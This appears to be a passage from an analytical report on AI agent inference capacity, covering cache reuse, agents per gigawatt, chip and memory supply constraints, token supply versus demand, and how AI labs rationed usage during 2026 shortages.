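The memory would probably be too slow for that many agents. Each agent has a 4.5-gigabyte cache in this example, and the rack has to read all of it for every token the agent generates. At 35 tokens per second, that is almost 160 gigabytes per second per agent. With the 30% memory efficiency that Epoch AI found, a GB200 rack could serve about 1,000 agents at this speed. Speculative decoding would raise that number, perhaps to the 2,400 that the arithmetic allows, because each read of the cache would yield several tokens.

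The caches also have to fit in memory, and a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 of this size after storing the parameters. That space would be nearly empty with 300 agents and no reuse, but it fills up with reuse, partly because the server has to keep an agent's cache while the agent isn't using it. In the recorded sessions, the median pause between requests, mostly for running tools, was 3.8 seconds, but about a tenth of the pauses lasted more than a minute. Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes by default.

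When HBM is full, a server can move caches to the host computer's ordinary memory (DRAM), which is larger but slower. Quilici and colleagues tested this on servers with eight Nvidia chips and 3 terabytes of DRAM.

| Server | Sessions at once | Room for cache in HBM (tokens) | Input found in HBM | Input found in DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × B300 | 384 | 43 million | 91% | 1.4% |
| 8 × B200 | 196 | 22 million | 73% | nearly 20% |

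A server with eight B300s has only 50% more HBM than one with eight B200s, but it has room for about twice as much cache. DeepSeek's parameters, at half a byte each, take up about 800 gigabytes on either server, which leaves around 0.7 terabytes on the B200s and 1.5 terabytes on the B300s. Once the parameters fit, extra memory can hold cache, which makes it especially valuable for agents.

Both servers had about 93% of the input cached in one memory or the other, but the B200 had to fetch far more of it from DRAM. The B200 had about as much cache space per session as the B300, so that doesn't explain the difference. A small cache may handle very long sessions and sudden bursts of sub-agents less well.

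Fetching a cache from slower memory is still much faster than recomputing it. In a test with AMD's software, a server reloaded the cache for 32,000 tokens from DRAM in 0.32 seconds, while processing the text again took 2.5 seconds. Solid-state drives can hold more than DRAM. Nexithon Technologies reports that the storage company WEKA and the neocloud Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one eight-chip B300 server. With a shared pool of drives, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens as with HBM alone, and the share of requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%.

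That result probably overstates what drives add. WEKA sells such storage, and the comparison was with a server that kept its caches only in HBM. A server that already used DRAM for caches would gain less. But the test does show the problem with relying on HBM alone, since 60% of that server's prefill repeated work from earlier in the same session.

Routing can waste the cache too. Each server, and sometimes each chip, keeps its own cache, so a request sent to the wrong one has to have its input processed again. In one AgentX run, four GB200 chips running the open model MiniMax M3 each kept a separate cache. Those caches supplied only 29% of the input, although 96% was reusable. Routers therefore have to track which chip holds which conversation, and that work grows with the number and length of conversations. Quilici and colleagues found that on the largest systems the router could become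 the bottleneck.

Sub-agents make routing harder. About 44% of the 393 sessions used them, with a median of four per session, and half of the sub-agents ran for less than about two and a quarter minutes. They often start with fresh context, so the server has little to reuse, and several may start at once. If the server deletes the main agent's much longer cache to make room for them, it has to rebuild that cache when they finish.

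### Agents per gigawatt, corrected

Tests with realistic sessions put the number of agents per rack well above 300. The B300 server in the table handled 48 sessions per chip, which would be about 3,500 on 72 chips. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives a similar figure from AgentPerf, a benchmark by the research firm Artificial Analysis. A GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro supported 57.5 agents per chip, or about 4,100 in all.

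The difference from Epoch AI's 300 comes partly from cache reuse and partly from what the tests count as an agent. In AgentX, many sessions are waiting for a tool at any given moment, and a typical reply is less than half the 1,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumes.

At the power use per chip of Colossus 2's second cluster, a gigawatt can run about 440,000 GB300 chips. At 57.5 agents per chip, that would support about 25 million agents. Mujtaba also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, or about 61 million per gigawatt, but that implies less than one kilowatt per chip. The chips at Colossus 2 need more than twice that, including servers and shared equipment.

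A reasonable estimate is 2 to 25 million agents per gigawatt. The upper part of that range is more realistic for coding agents that use a model like DeepSeek's on a well-run system. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, so running one agent all year would cost between $340 and about $4,500 in computing.

The largest commercial models probably fall lower in the range. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, and Quilici and colleagues put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Small models fall higher. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models.

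Speed also affects how many chips a lab needs. SemiAnalysis measured a GB300 rack running the open model GLM 5.3 at 15,727 tokens per second per chip when each user got 152 tokens per second, and at 3,637 when each user got 274. Making the agents 80% faster cut each chip's output by more than three quarters, so a lab that sells fast agents needs many more chips to produce the same number of tokens as one that sells slow agents.

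### A better measure than H100-equivalents

Agents depend heavily on memory and the links between chips, so counting H100-equivalents can be badly misleading. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* describes as a way to compare chips on more than computing speed. The index estimates how many tokens a chip can produce on a fixed agentic workload and expresses the result in GB300s.

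By this index a GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies, but only 2.5 times its eight-bit computing speed. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, though both use the same generation of chip. With 72 linked chips, engineers can spread a model's experts more widely. Each chip then holds fewer parameters, which leaves more room for caches, and each expert serves more users at once. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that frontier labs run their models this way and also give prefill and decode separate groups of chips.

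The GB300's advantage over the H100 is smaller per megawatt than per chip, because the GB300 uses more power. An H100 at Colossus 1 needed about 1.4 kilowatts, and a GB300 at Colossus 2 needs about 2.3, so the 25-fold advantage per chip falls to about 15-fold per megawatt. NVIDIA cites a similar figure from AgentPerf, up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as on Hopper, the H100's generation.

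On this measure, Colossus 1 seems to have much less capacity than its size suggests. Its estimated 150,000 H100s would have the agent capacity of only 6,000 GB300s. If a GB200 is worth at least half a GB300, the site's 20,000 GB200s would have more capacity than all its H100s combined. The older chips can still serve customers, but they suit smaller models and shorter requests better than large models with long contexts.

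The index comes from a model of the hardware, but real results also change with the software. Before August 21, 2026, AMD's MI355X chip matched Nvidia's B200 per dollar in one of the AgentX comparisons. Then improvements to the serving software put the B200 ahead. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that in late November, Amazon's Trainium3 beat the GB300 rack by 4% on GLM, and by more per dollar, although Nvidia's system began its replies sooner. Nvidia's lead in serving agents is therefore less secure than a comparison with its own older chips suggests.

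Better chips could also reduce the value of sites that are already full. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents grew much faster than raw compute, which grew 2.6-fold. Koparkar puts Vera Rubin's agentic output per megawatt at up to 30 times that of the GB300. That is the seller's best case, and most buyers will get less. But even a fivefold gain would let a 250-megawatt site with the new chips match a 1.25-gigawatt site full of GB300s, which would be about the size of Colossus 2.

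### Why inference doesn't need one giant site

In most of these tests, each copy of a model ran on a few dozen chips or fewer. For MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion parameters, the best setup in AgentX used two B300s per copy. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits on an eight-chip server, but one of its larger setups used 40 chips of a GB300 rack, 24 for prefill and 16 for decode.

Even very large models fit in one rack. Kimi K3 is too big for a server with eight B200s, but at half a byte per parameter it takes 1.4 terabytes, about a tenth of the memory in a GB200 rack. A model would need more than 20 trillion parameters to fill the rack by itself, and a lab could spread a model that large over two or three racks.

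The copies of a model that serve agents don't have to communicate with one another, unlike the copies in a pretraining run, because agents in different racks run independently. The heavy traffic during inference, such as moving caches between prefill and decode chips, stays within a copy or between neighboring machines. A gigawatt of inference is therefore thousands of small systems, and it matters little whether they share a campus.

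SpaceX's Colossus 2 site reflects this difference. Musk has described a building there that has simpler networking because it is for inference, which suggests the company doesn't expect to use every hall for one enormous training run.

Distance adds little time to agent sessions, even though the recorded sessions average about 400 requests each. If every request travelled from Tokyo to Texas and back, a whole session would take about 40 seconds longer. The pauses for tools alone would typically add up to more than 25 minutes, though some overlap.

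An agent normally has to return to the site that holds its cache, but it can move if that site fails or fills up. The text of an 88,000-token conversation is less than a megabyte, so another site can receive it almost at once and rebuild the cache with one full prefill. Repeating that prefill at every step would be wasteful, but an occasional move adds little computation.

A large site can share spare chips and storage among more users, and its owner can switch halls between training and inference as demand changes. But a site well under a gigawatt can get most of the benefit of sharing. Ten megawatts would run about 64 GB200 racks, enough for 19,000 agents on Epoch AI's pessimistic figures and many times that with good caching.

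A lab can therefore serve agents about as well from a hundred such sites as from one campus. It would still need the same total number of chips, and they would have to be the right kind, because H100s would support only about a fifteenth as many agents on large models as GB300s using the same power.

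## Chips, memory and the world's supply of tokens

AI chips come from a few factories, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. Nvidia, Google or Amazon designs a chip, and TSMC in Taiwan makes its logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which mounts the dies and the memory on one base. This last step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main method is CoWoS.

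A shortage of dies, memory or packaging limits every lab at once, while a power shortage delays one site. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production now limits new compute more than power does. The main limit still differs between companies. Microsoft was mainly worried about energy in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said a few months later that their problem was now chips.

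### Which part runs short

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's HBM, by value, and more than 90% of its CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A designer that wanted more dies could outbid a phone maker for them, but almost all the other buyers of HBM and packaging were AI chip designers too.

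Packaging has since become less of a problem. TSMC could process 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis considered packaging supply tight but easing, according to CNAS.

The supply of logic dies tightened during 2025, although Epoch AI's 12% figure seems to leave plenty of room. That figure covers several generations of TSMC's production lines, but the newest AI chips, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's latest TPU, all need the 3-nanometer line. TSMC used about 70% of that line's capacity in early 2025 and about 100% by the end of the year. It also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, in case AI demand collapses.

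Agents add to the pressure on these lines because they also need ordinary processors (CPUs) to run their tools. Chatbots needed about one CPU for every four to eight AI chips. AMD, which sells both, now sees agentic systems moving toward one CPU per AI chip, according to Quartz (2026).

Memory supply is harder to expand than the 90% figure suggests. Each extra gigabyte of HBM uses silicon wafer that could have made three to four gigabytes of ordinary memory for phones and computers. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

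Chip manufacturers have been slow to build factories because past booms ruined many of them. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today. TSMC and the memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as AI demand took off. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

TSMC is now expanding quickly. 张, in *台积电法说会*, reports nearly 25 projects under way and $60–64 billion of investment in 2026. But TSMC's second Arizona factory will not start until the third quarter of 2027, and the extra 3-nanometer factory it announced in October will not start volume production until the first half of 2028.

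TSMC has become more pessimistic about when chip supply will catch up with demand. In April 2026, its chief executive told investors that this would happen in 2027. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in October the company said supply would be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC had checked whether its customers had the power and money to use the chips they were ordering, and had sent teams to the United States to look at power supplies and data center construction. TSMC has reasons to talk up demand, but it would also lose money if it built factories for orders that never came.

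### Who has reserved the supply

*2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026) reported in August that manufacturers had already settled much of their 2027 allocation. A Chinese account of that report, 鲍's *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”*, adds that all three makers had allocated their entire 2027 output of HBM and ordinary working memory. Buyers typically got 60–70% of what they asked for, and many paid deposits.

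Long contracts now cover much of this output. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, October 2026) describes agreements of three to five years with AI and cloud companies. SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity this way, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). The rest of the 2027 output went to buyers without long contracts, including smaller ones.

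These figures may overstate how much memory buyers need. A buyer that expects to get two thirds of its order may order more than it needs. Many chip buyers placed duplicate orders after the pandemic, which left manufacturers with too much capacity. Investors also have doubts. When SK Hynix warned in October that the shortage could last through 2030, its shares were at about half their mid-year peak.

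Nvidia and Apple have the largest allocations of TSMC's advanced production and packaging, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Amazon has recently gained more 3-nanometer capacity for its own chips. To back its position, Nvidia has made commitments to suppliers and customers that Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts at $540 billion, about five times the $107.6 billion it earned from data centers that quarter. It has also announced agreements with two makers of the thin boards that chips are mounted on.

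Most of these reservations belong to chip designers and cloud companies, so an AI lab usually depends on one of them for its share. Money alone may not get a lab more chips quickly. Even Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips, reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and didn't get it.

### Google's TPUs

Google's TPUs are the largest alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Early in 2026, Google seemed to have reserved too little capacity to make them, and analysts cut their forecasts for the year from four million chips to three million, reportedly because of packaging constraints.

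According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are also more powerful. Those chips provide more compute than all of Colossus 2. At that rate, Google would receive 3.2 million TPUs a year.

Google's TPUs also benefit rivals such as Anthropic, which uses them on a large scale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that 2026 was to be the first year Google was not the only direct customer for the chips. These figures count delivered chips, which can take months to get running.

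The large chip designers' combined quarterly sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found hints of a further slowdown but thought they might reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin generation. Rubin's first $20 billion of sales came in the following quarter, which fits that explanation.

### How many tokens the chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI applied its model of a single rack to all of the roughly 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could together generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs, and 500 million with the 128,000-token inputs typical of long agent sessions. These rates amount to between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for every person on Earth.

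These totals cover only two chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The rest included TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's older models. If the other chips were equally good at inference, the totals would be two and a half times as high, but an H100 produces far fewer tokens for its computing speed than the two counted here.

The totals also assume that every chip serves customers around the clock. But OpenAI uses only about half its compute for inference, and Anthropic devotes an even smaller share of its compute budget to serving customers. Demand for agents is likely to peak during working hours, and some commercial models are larger than Kimi. These factors lower the real supply, perhaps by as much as the missing chips would raise it.

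Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year. It based this on the growth of compute, which is slower than the growth of memory bandwidth. AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and Epoch AI found that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year.

### How many tokens people want

Nobody measures demand for tokens directly, so Epoch AI used several substitutes:

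- Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products.
- The newsletter Exponential View estimated 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter for all providers, or about 5 billion per second.
- Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi.
- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day if they sent 25 input tokens for each one they received.

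Epoch AI then applied the last two figures to the world's roughly 30 million programmers. In a 2025 survey, 47% of programmers used AI every day, which implies about 14 million daily users. If they all used tokens at the same rate as Meta's staff, they would need about 200 million output tokens per second. At Apple's limit, they would need 4 billion.

The first two figures grew about tenfold in a year, but they cover every kind of token. Most of those tokens are probably input, which is much cheaper to process than output, especially when cached. Many of Google's tokens come from short search summaries, which a small model can write. Apple's figure is a spending limit, so most engineers may use much less.

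The tenfold growth is also a weak guide to demand for large models at a fixed price. Prices changed during the year, and small models became good enough for work that once needed large ones. If tokens served grew tenfold while the capacity to serve a fixed model grew only 3.4-fold, providers must have had spare chips or needed less computation per token. But a count of tokens served leaves out unmet demand from customers whom labs slowed down or turned away.

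### When demand would overtake supply

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand gains on supply by a factor of about 2.9 each year. The time until they meet is then:

years = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

With a supply of 20 billion tokens per second and a demand of 5 billion, this gives 1.3 years. But the demand figure includes input tokens, while the supply figure counts only output. If a ninth of the tokens are output, as with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, demand for output is about 560 million tokens per second and the result becomes 3.3 years. The table adds cases with longer inputs.

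| Demand | Output demanded (per second) | Input length assumed for supply | Output supplied (per second) | Years until demand catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All providers, every token counted as output | 5 billion | 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.3 |
| All providers, 1 token in 9 is output | 560 million | 8,000 | 20 billion | 3.3 |
| All providers, 1 token in 129 is output | 39 million | 128,000 | 500 million | 2.4 |
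| Programmers at Apple's limit | 4 billion | 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.4 |
| Programmers at Apple's limit | 4 billion | 128,000 | 500 million | Already short |

A reasonable starting point for counting the years is about May 2026, because chips sold by the end of 2025 took three to six months to come into use. Demand would then catch up around September 2027 in the first row and two years later in the second. The second row is the fairer comparison because it counts output on both sides.

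Epoch AI based its warning about agents on the last row, concluding that Blackwell chips would struggle to serve programmers' potential demand with 128,000-token requests. That row overstates the gap. The demand figure of 4 billion assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, whereas the supply figure of 500 million assumes 128. If the programmers used the same total number of tokens in 128,000-token requests, they would receive about 800 million output tokens per second, which is 1.6 times the supply rather than eight times. At Meta's rate of use, they would receive only about 30 million.

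Caching narrows the gap further, since it could let a GB200 rack run about 1,000 long-context agents at once instead of 300. If the GB300 racks performed no better, all the racks together would generate about 1.7 billion tokens per second, enough for even the Apple case. Long-context supply may therefore already fall short, but only if use is very heavy or much of the hardware is busy with other work. A single lab can run short well before the world does, as Anthropic's cuts to its peak-hour quotas show.

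### Agent capacity is growing faster than compute

Li found in November that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. This growth in capacity improves the outlook for agents.

With supply growing 4.6-fold a year and demand tenfold, demand gains on supply by a factor of only 2.2 a year. The 2.4 years in the table's third row become 3.3, which moves the crossing from late 2028 to about September 2029. The 1.3 years in the first row would become 1.8, but the 4.6-fold rate suits that row less well because short requests depend more on raw computing speed. That speed grew more slowly than the 3.4-fold rate Epoch AI used in May. At 2.6-fold, the first row's crossing would come after only one year.

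The finding also makes the age of a lab's chips more important. If a lab had increased its compute 2.6-fold by renting more chips of the kind it already had, it would have kept its share of the world's compute but lost more than 40% of its share of agent capacity. A lab that gets each new generation of chips early can increase its share of agent capacity without having the most compute.

### How much of the world's compute the labs use

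Epoch AI estimates that the five largest labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate starts from total sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. OpenAI used 10–15% of the running total, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30%. Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers used perhaps another 5%.

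Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI compute, but their AI labs probably used only about half of that.

The rest of the world's chips were also in use. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses using Gemini models. Epoch AI has not broken down the remainder, but thinks some of it goes to smaller language-model companies, open models, image and video generators, biology and robotics.

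The leading labs are taking a growing share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and both growth rates continue. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

After that, the two could grow no faster than the factories allowed. Even with better chips, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from about $1 trillion, to keep up fourfold growth. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

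### Absolute shortage, or a question of who holds the chips

In 2026 the labs were short of chips mainly because of who held them. The world had enough chips to serve the tokens people were using, but many were doing other work or were under contract to someone else. The five largest cloud and technology companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A lab with a good contract with one of these companies could grow quickly while other labs had to wait.

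Rental prices suggest that little computing capacity was spare. CNAS found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more per hour in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. If many chips had been idle, the price of such an old one should have fallen. A lab that needed more capacity could still get it, but usually by taking it from another user.

For the next year or two, no buyer can add much factory capacity for HBM or 3-nanometer chips, whatever it pays, so one company's extra chips mean fewer for someone else. If the third row of the table is about right, a worldwide shortage of agent capacity is still two or three years away, and some of the new factories should be open by then. Until then, companies that reserved supply early have an advantage that rivals can't quickly copy. That advantage goes first to chip designers and cloud companies, and most AI labs benefit only through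 them.

SpaceX's plan to go from 2 to 10 gigawatts in 2027 shows how much these reservations matter. With chips like those at Colossus 2, the expansion would take about 9.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly 70% of all the AI compute sold worldwide in 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, that would be more than a tenth of the 2027 total, and SpaceX must compete with Google, Amazon and Microsoft for deliveries. Musk also wants to make chips in his own factory, Terafab. TSMC confirmed in October that it was discussing the project but insisted on operating any plant itself. Construction takes two to four years, so Terafab is unlikely to supply chips for the halls SpaceX wants to fill in 2027.

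## How labs rationed agents when capacity ran short

Until new chip factories open, a lab with more requests than its chips can handle has to choose which requests to serve and how well. Labs get into this position because they buy capacity before they know how much customers will want. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that buying too much erodes a lab's margins, while buying too little leaves it unable to meet demand. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that Anthropic has to keep paying for its cloud contracts even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. A lab that buys less to limit this risk will therefore sometimes run short of capacity.

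### Six ways to ration

The most direct way to reduce demand is to raise the price. A higher price brings in money and leaves the chips to the customers who value them most, but it leads customers to economize. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Ration Premium AI as Company Budgets Hold* (2026) reports that big technology companies now cap what each employee can spend on AI, and that companies are moving work to cheaper open models. *AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) describes a survey by the software company Cloudera in which 89% of organizations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans that year because of token costs. The survey is a vendor's, and "redesigned" could cover small changes.

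Labs have mostly preferred quotas, at least for subscribers. Lennart Heim, a researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that a subscriber who uses an AI model ten times as heavily costs the lab roughly ten times as much but pays the same flat $20 a month. A quota limits the loss on the heaviest users and still lets everyone try the product.

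The drawback is that customers may not know what they have bought. A US judge dismissed some claims over Anthropic's promise of "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max plans but let key ones go ahead, according to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026).

A lab can also tighten quotas only at busy times. This wastes little capacity, because people use the models most while they are awake and the lab can use the chips for research at night. But it mostly affects customers in the middle of their working day.

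Slowing the service down can save a lot of chips, as the SemiAnalysis speed test on a GB300 rack showed. Someone chatting might not notice, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps would finish much later.

Labs can save chips less visibly by making smaller models the default. ChatGPT's Auto mode selects the model that answers each question, and Anthropic made its smaller Sonnet model the default in place of its largest. Heim thinks people often use a far stronger model than they need, so much of this saving may be harmless. But if a lab gives a hard task to a model that is too weak, the customer may conclude that the product has become worse.

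Finally, a lab can close a product or hold it back. That frees all the chips the product would have used, but the lab gives up the product's customers.

### Anthropic's spring of shortages

Claude subscribers have a usage allowance for each five-hour session. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users exhausted it in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowance would run out faster at peak hours. By one unconfirmed estimate, the change affected about 7% of users, probably including many who ran agents all day.

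Anthropic's Lydia Hallie attributed the usage drain mainly to the tighter peak limits and to coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. She advised customers to reduce their usage by starting new sessions instead of continuing old ones, turning off extended thinking when they didn't need it, and using Sonnet instead of Opus, which used up the allowance about twice as fast.

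Anthropic also stopped OpenClaw and some other outside agent tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. These tools can keep running a model while nobody is at the keyboard, so a single subscription could cost Anthropic far more than it brought in.

Many customers also complained that Claude Code's work had become worse. Anthropic first suggested that nothing was wrong, then traced the decline to three of its own mistakes, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. The last column of the table is an inference from what each change did.

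| Introduced | What changed | Likely effect on computing per task |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Lower |
| March 26 | A bug made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning in a session | Higher |
| April 16 | An instruction limited replies between tool calls to 25 words | Lower |

Anthropic had fixed all three by April 20, and three days later it reset every subscriber's usage limits.

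Many users suspected that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to save chips. The three mistakes only partly fit this theory. Two of them would have saved computing power, and Anthropic said it made the first to reduce delays, which can be a sign of overloaded chips. But the other, a bug, wasted computing power and used up people's allowances faster. Customers who used Claude through the API, which lets other software call the model, were unaffected, which suggests that the fault was in Claude Code, not the model. Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose, though it told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

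Other changes that spring look more like deliberate rationing. Anthropic moved business customers to usage-based pricing, which one analyst thought could triple heavy users' bills. It also showed about 2% of new sign-ups a price list that dropped Claude Code from the $20 plan, and later called this a test. Meanwhile, it offered its largest model, Mythos, only to selected big companies. Anthropic plausibly attributed this to the model's hacking abilities, but limiting access also reduced the demand for chips.

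### What changed on May 6

On May 6, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans, removed the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic also announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, which describes these changes, that it would rent all of Colossus 1. In *The Pulse*, Gergely quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that day that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen something more like eightyfold.

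Anthropic credited the SpaceX deal and its other recent compute deals for the higher limits. This is rough evidence that the earlier limits existed because chips were short.

The 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 would add about 15% to Anthropic's total capacity, which 22V Research (2026) puts at about 2 gigawatts at the start of the year. As Downing reported, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of the year went to serving customers. If its power was divided in the same way, at most about 670 megawatts served customers, and Colossus 1 could add nearly half as much again. The gain for agents would be smaller because most of the site's chips are old H100s, but doubling the limit doesn't require twice the chips, since many subscribers never reach it.

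All three changes took effect immediately, but the SpaceX capacity was due only "within the month". Anthropic must therefore have served the extra use in the first days or weeks mostly with chips it already had. Some of these may have come from its deals with Amazon and others, and some from research. Anthropic could also keep less capacity in reserve because it expected 220,000 more chips shortly.

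By then, Anthropic had also fixed the bug that wasted tokens and made Claude Code more efficient. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on April 23 and said its coding agent, Codex, had 4 million active users, while Anthropic's customers were posting about canceling. Anthropic might have loosened the limits to keep those customers even without SpaceX, by giving its researchers fewer chips.

Anthropic went from widespread complaints to higher limits in about six weeks, using a competitor's data center. The prospect of new chips probably allowed it to raise the limits, and competition probably made it do so quickly. This is evidence that a lab needs access to capacity, but not that it needs to own any.

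Doubling the five-hour limit gave only partial relief. It let people do more in one sitting, but the announcement did not mention Claude's weekly quotas, and someone who had already reached a weekly quota gained nothing. In August, The AI Downside's *'The Claude Pro Is Consumed Within an Hour'* (2026) collected posts from developers who said they were still running out within an hour. In October, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

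### Rationing at OpenAI and GitHub

OpenAI rationed too, although it had more compute. In the spring it began shutting down Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using Codex each week rose to 4 million. Generating video takes a lot of compute, and programmers are more likely to pay for what they use, so closing Sora probably cost OpenAI less than limiting Codex would have.

As a result, OpenAI could be more generous to programmers. Scientific American's interviewer noted that Codex gave more usage for the money than Claude Code, and Heim replied that OpenAI "simply" had more compute. That summer OpenAI also removed the five-hour cap on Codex for Plus subscribers. But even with the most capacity of any lab, it could not go without a session limit for more than a few months. It brought the cap back in late August, according to The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour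 Increments’* (2026).

GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, chose a different kind of quota in 2025. It gave subscribers to its Copilot assistant a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a request to a larger model could count as several. A monthly allowance is easier to plan around than one that shrinks at peak hours, but it does less to move work to quiet times.

### How many companies hit the limits

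In its November 2026 AI Tools Pulse survey, the research firm Futurum asked companies whether "rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances" had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The analyst Nick Patience reported that 62% of companies using Claude said yes, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

Patience gives no sample size, but the gap between Claude and the others would be convincing even in a small survey. If each figure came from a separate group of only 30 companies, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 25 points. The 5-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini may be due to chance unless each group had about 700 companies or more.

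It is harder to judge how much of the gap comes from a shortage of chips. The wording includes plan allowances, so a company that used up a small plan would count as blocked even if the lab had chips to spare. Companies also use Claude heavily for programming, and agents reach any given limit sooner than people who chat. Claude could therefore have come out worst even if all three labs were equally generous.

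In the survey, limits were common everywhere. About a third of Gemini's business users hit them, although Google has more compute than almost anyone. Much of that compute is used for other work.

### Compute and customers compared

If capacity decided who could sell agents, the labs with the most compute should have had the most agent customers in 2026. The next table compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with the best available signs of each lab's business. The third column comes from an Ipsos (2026) survey of 2,021 US adults. The data on Google's business customers come from VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a September survey of organizations with at least 100 employees. Anthropic's revenue is from its stock market filing, as reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). The Meta entry comes from Hale's *Meta and Microsoft want to stop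 their employees using Claude* (2026), and the SpaceXAI entry comes from a February survey of AI tools by Gergely's newsletter.

| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | US adults using its assistant in a week, March 2026 | Signs of agent business in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 31% | 4 million Codex users in April |
| Google | 1.58 million | 21% | 68% of organizations used Google Cloud or Gemini for AI in production |
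| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 3% | $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, mostly from businesses |
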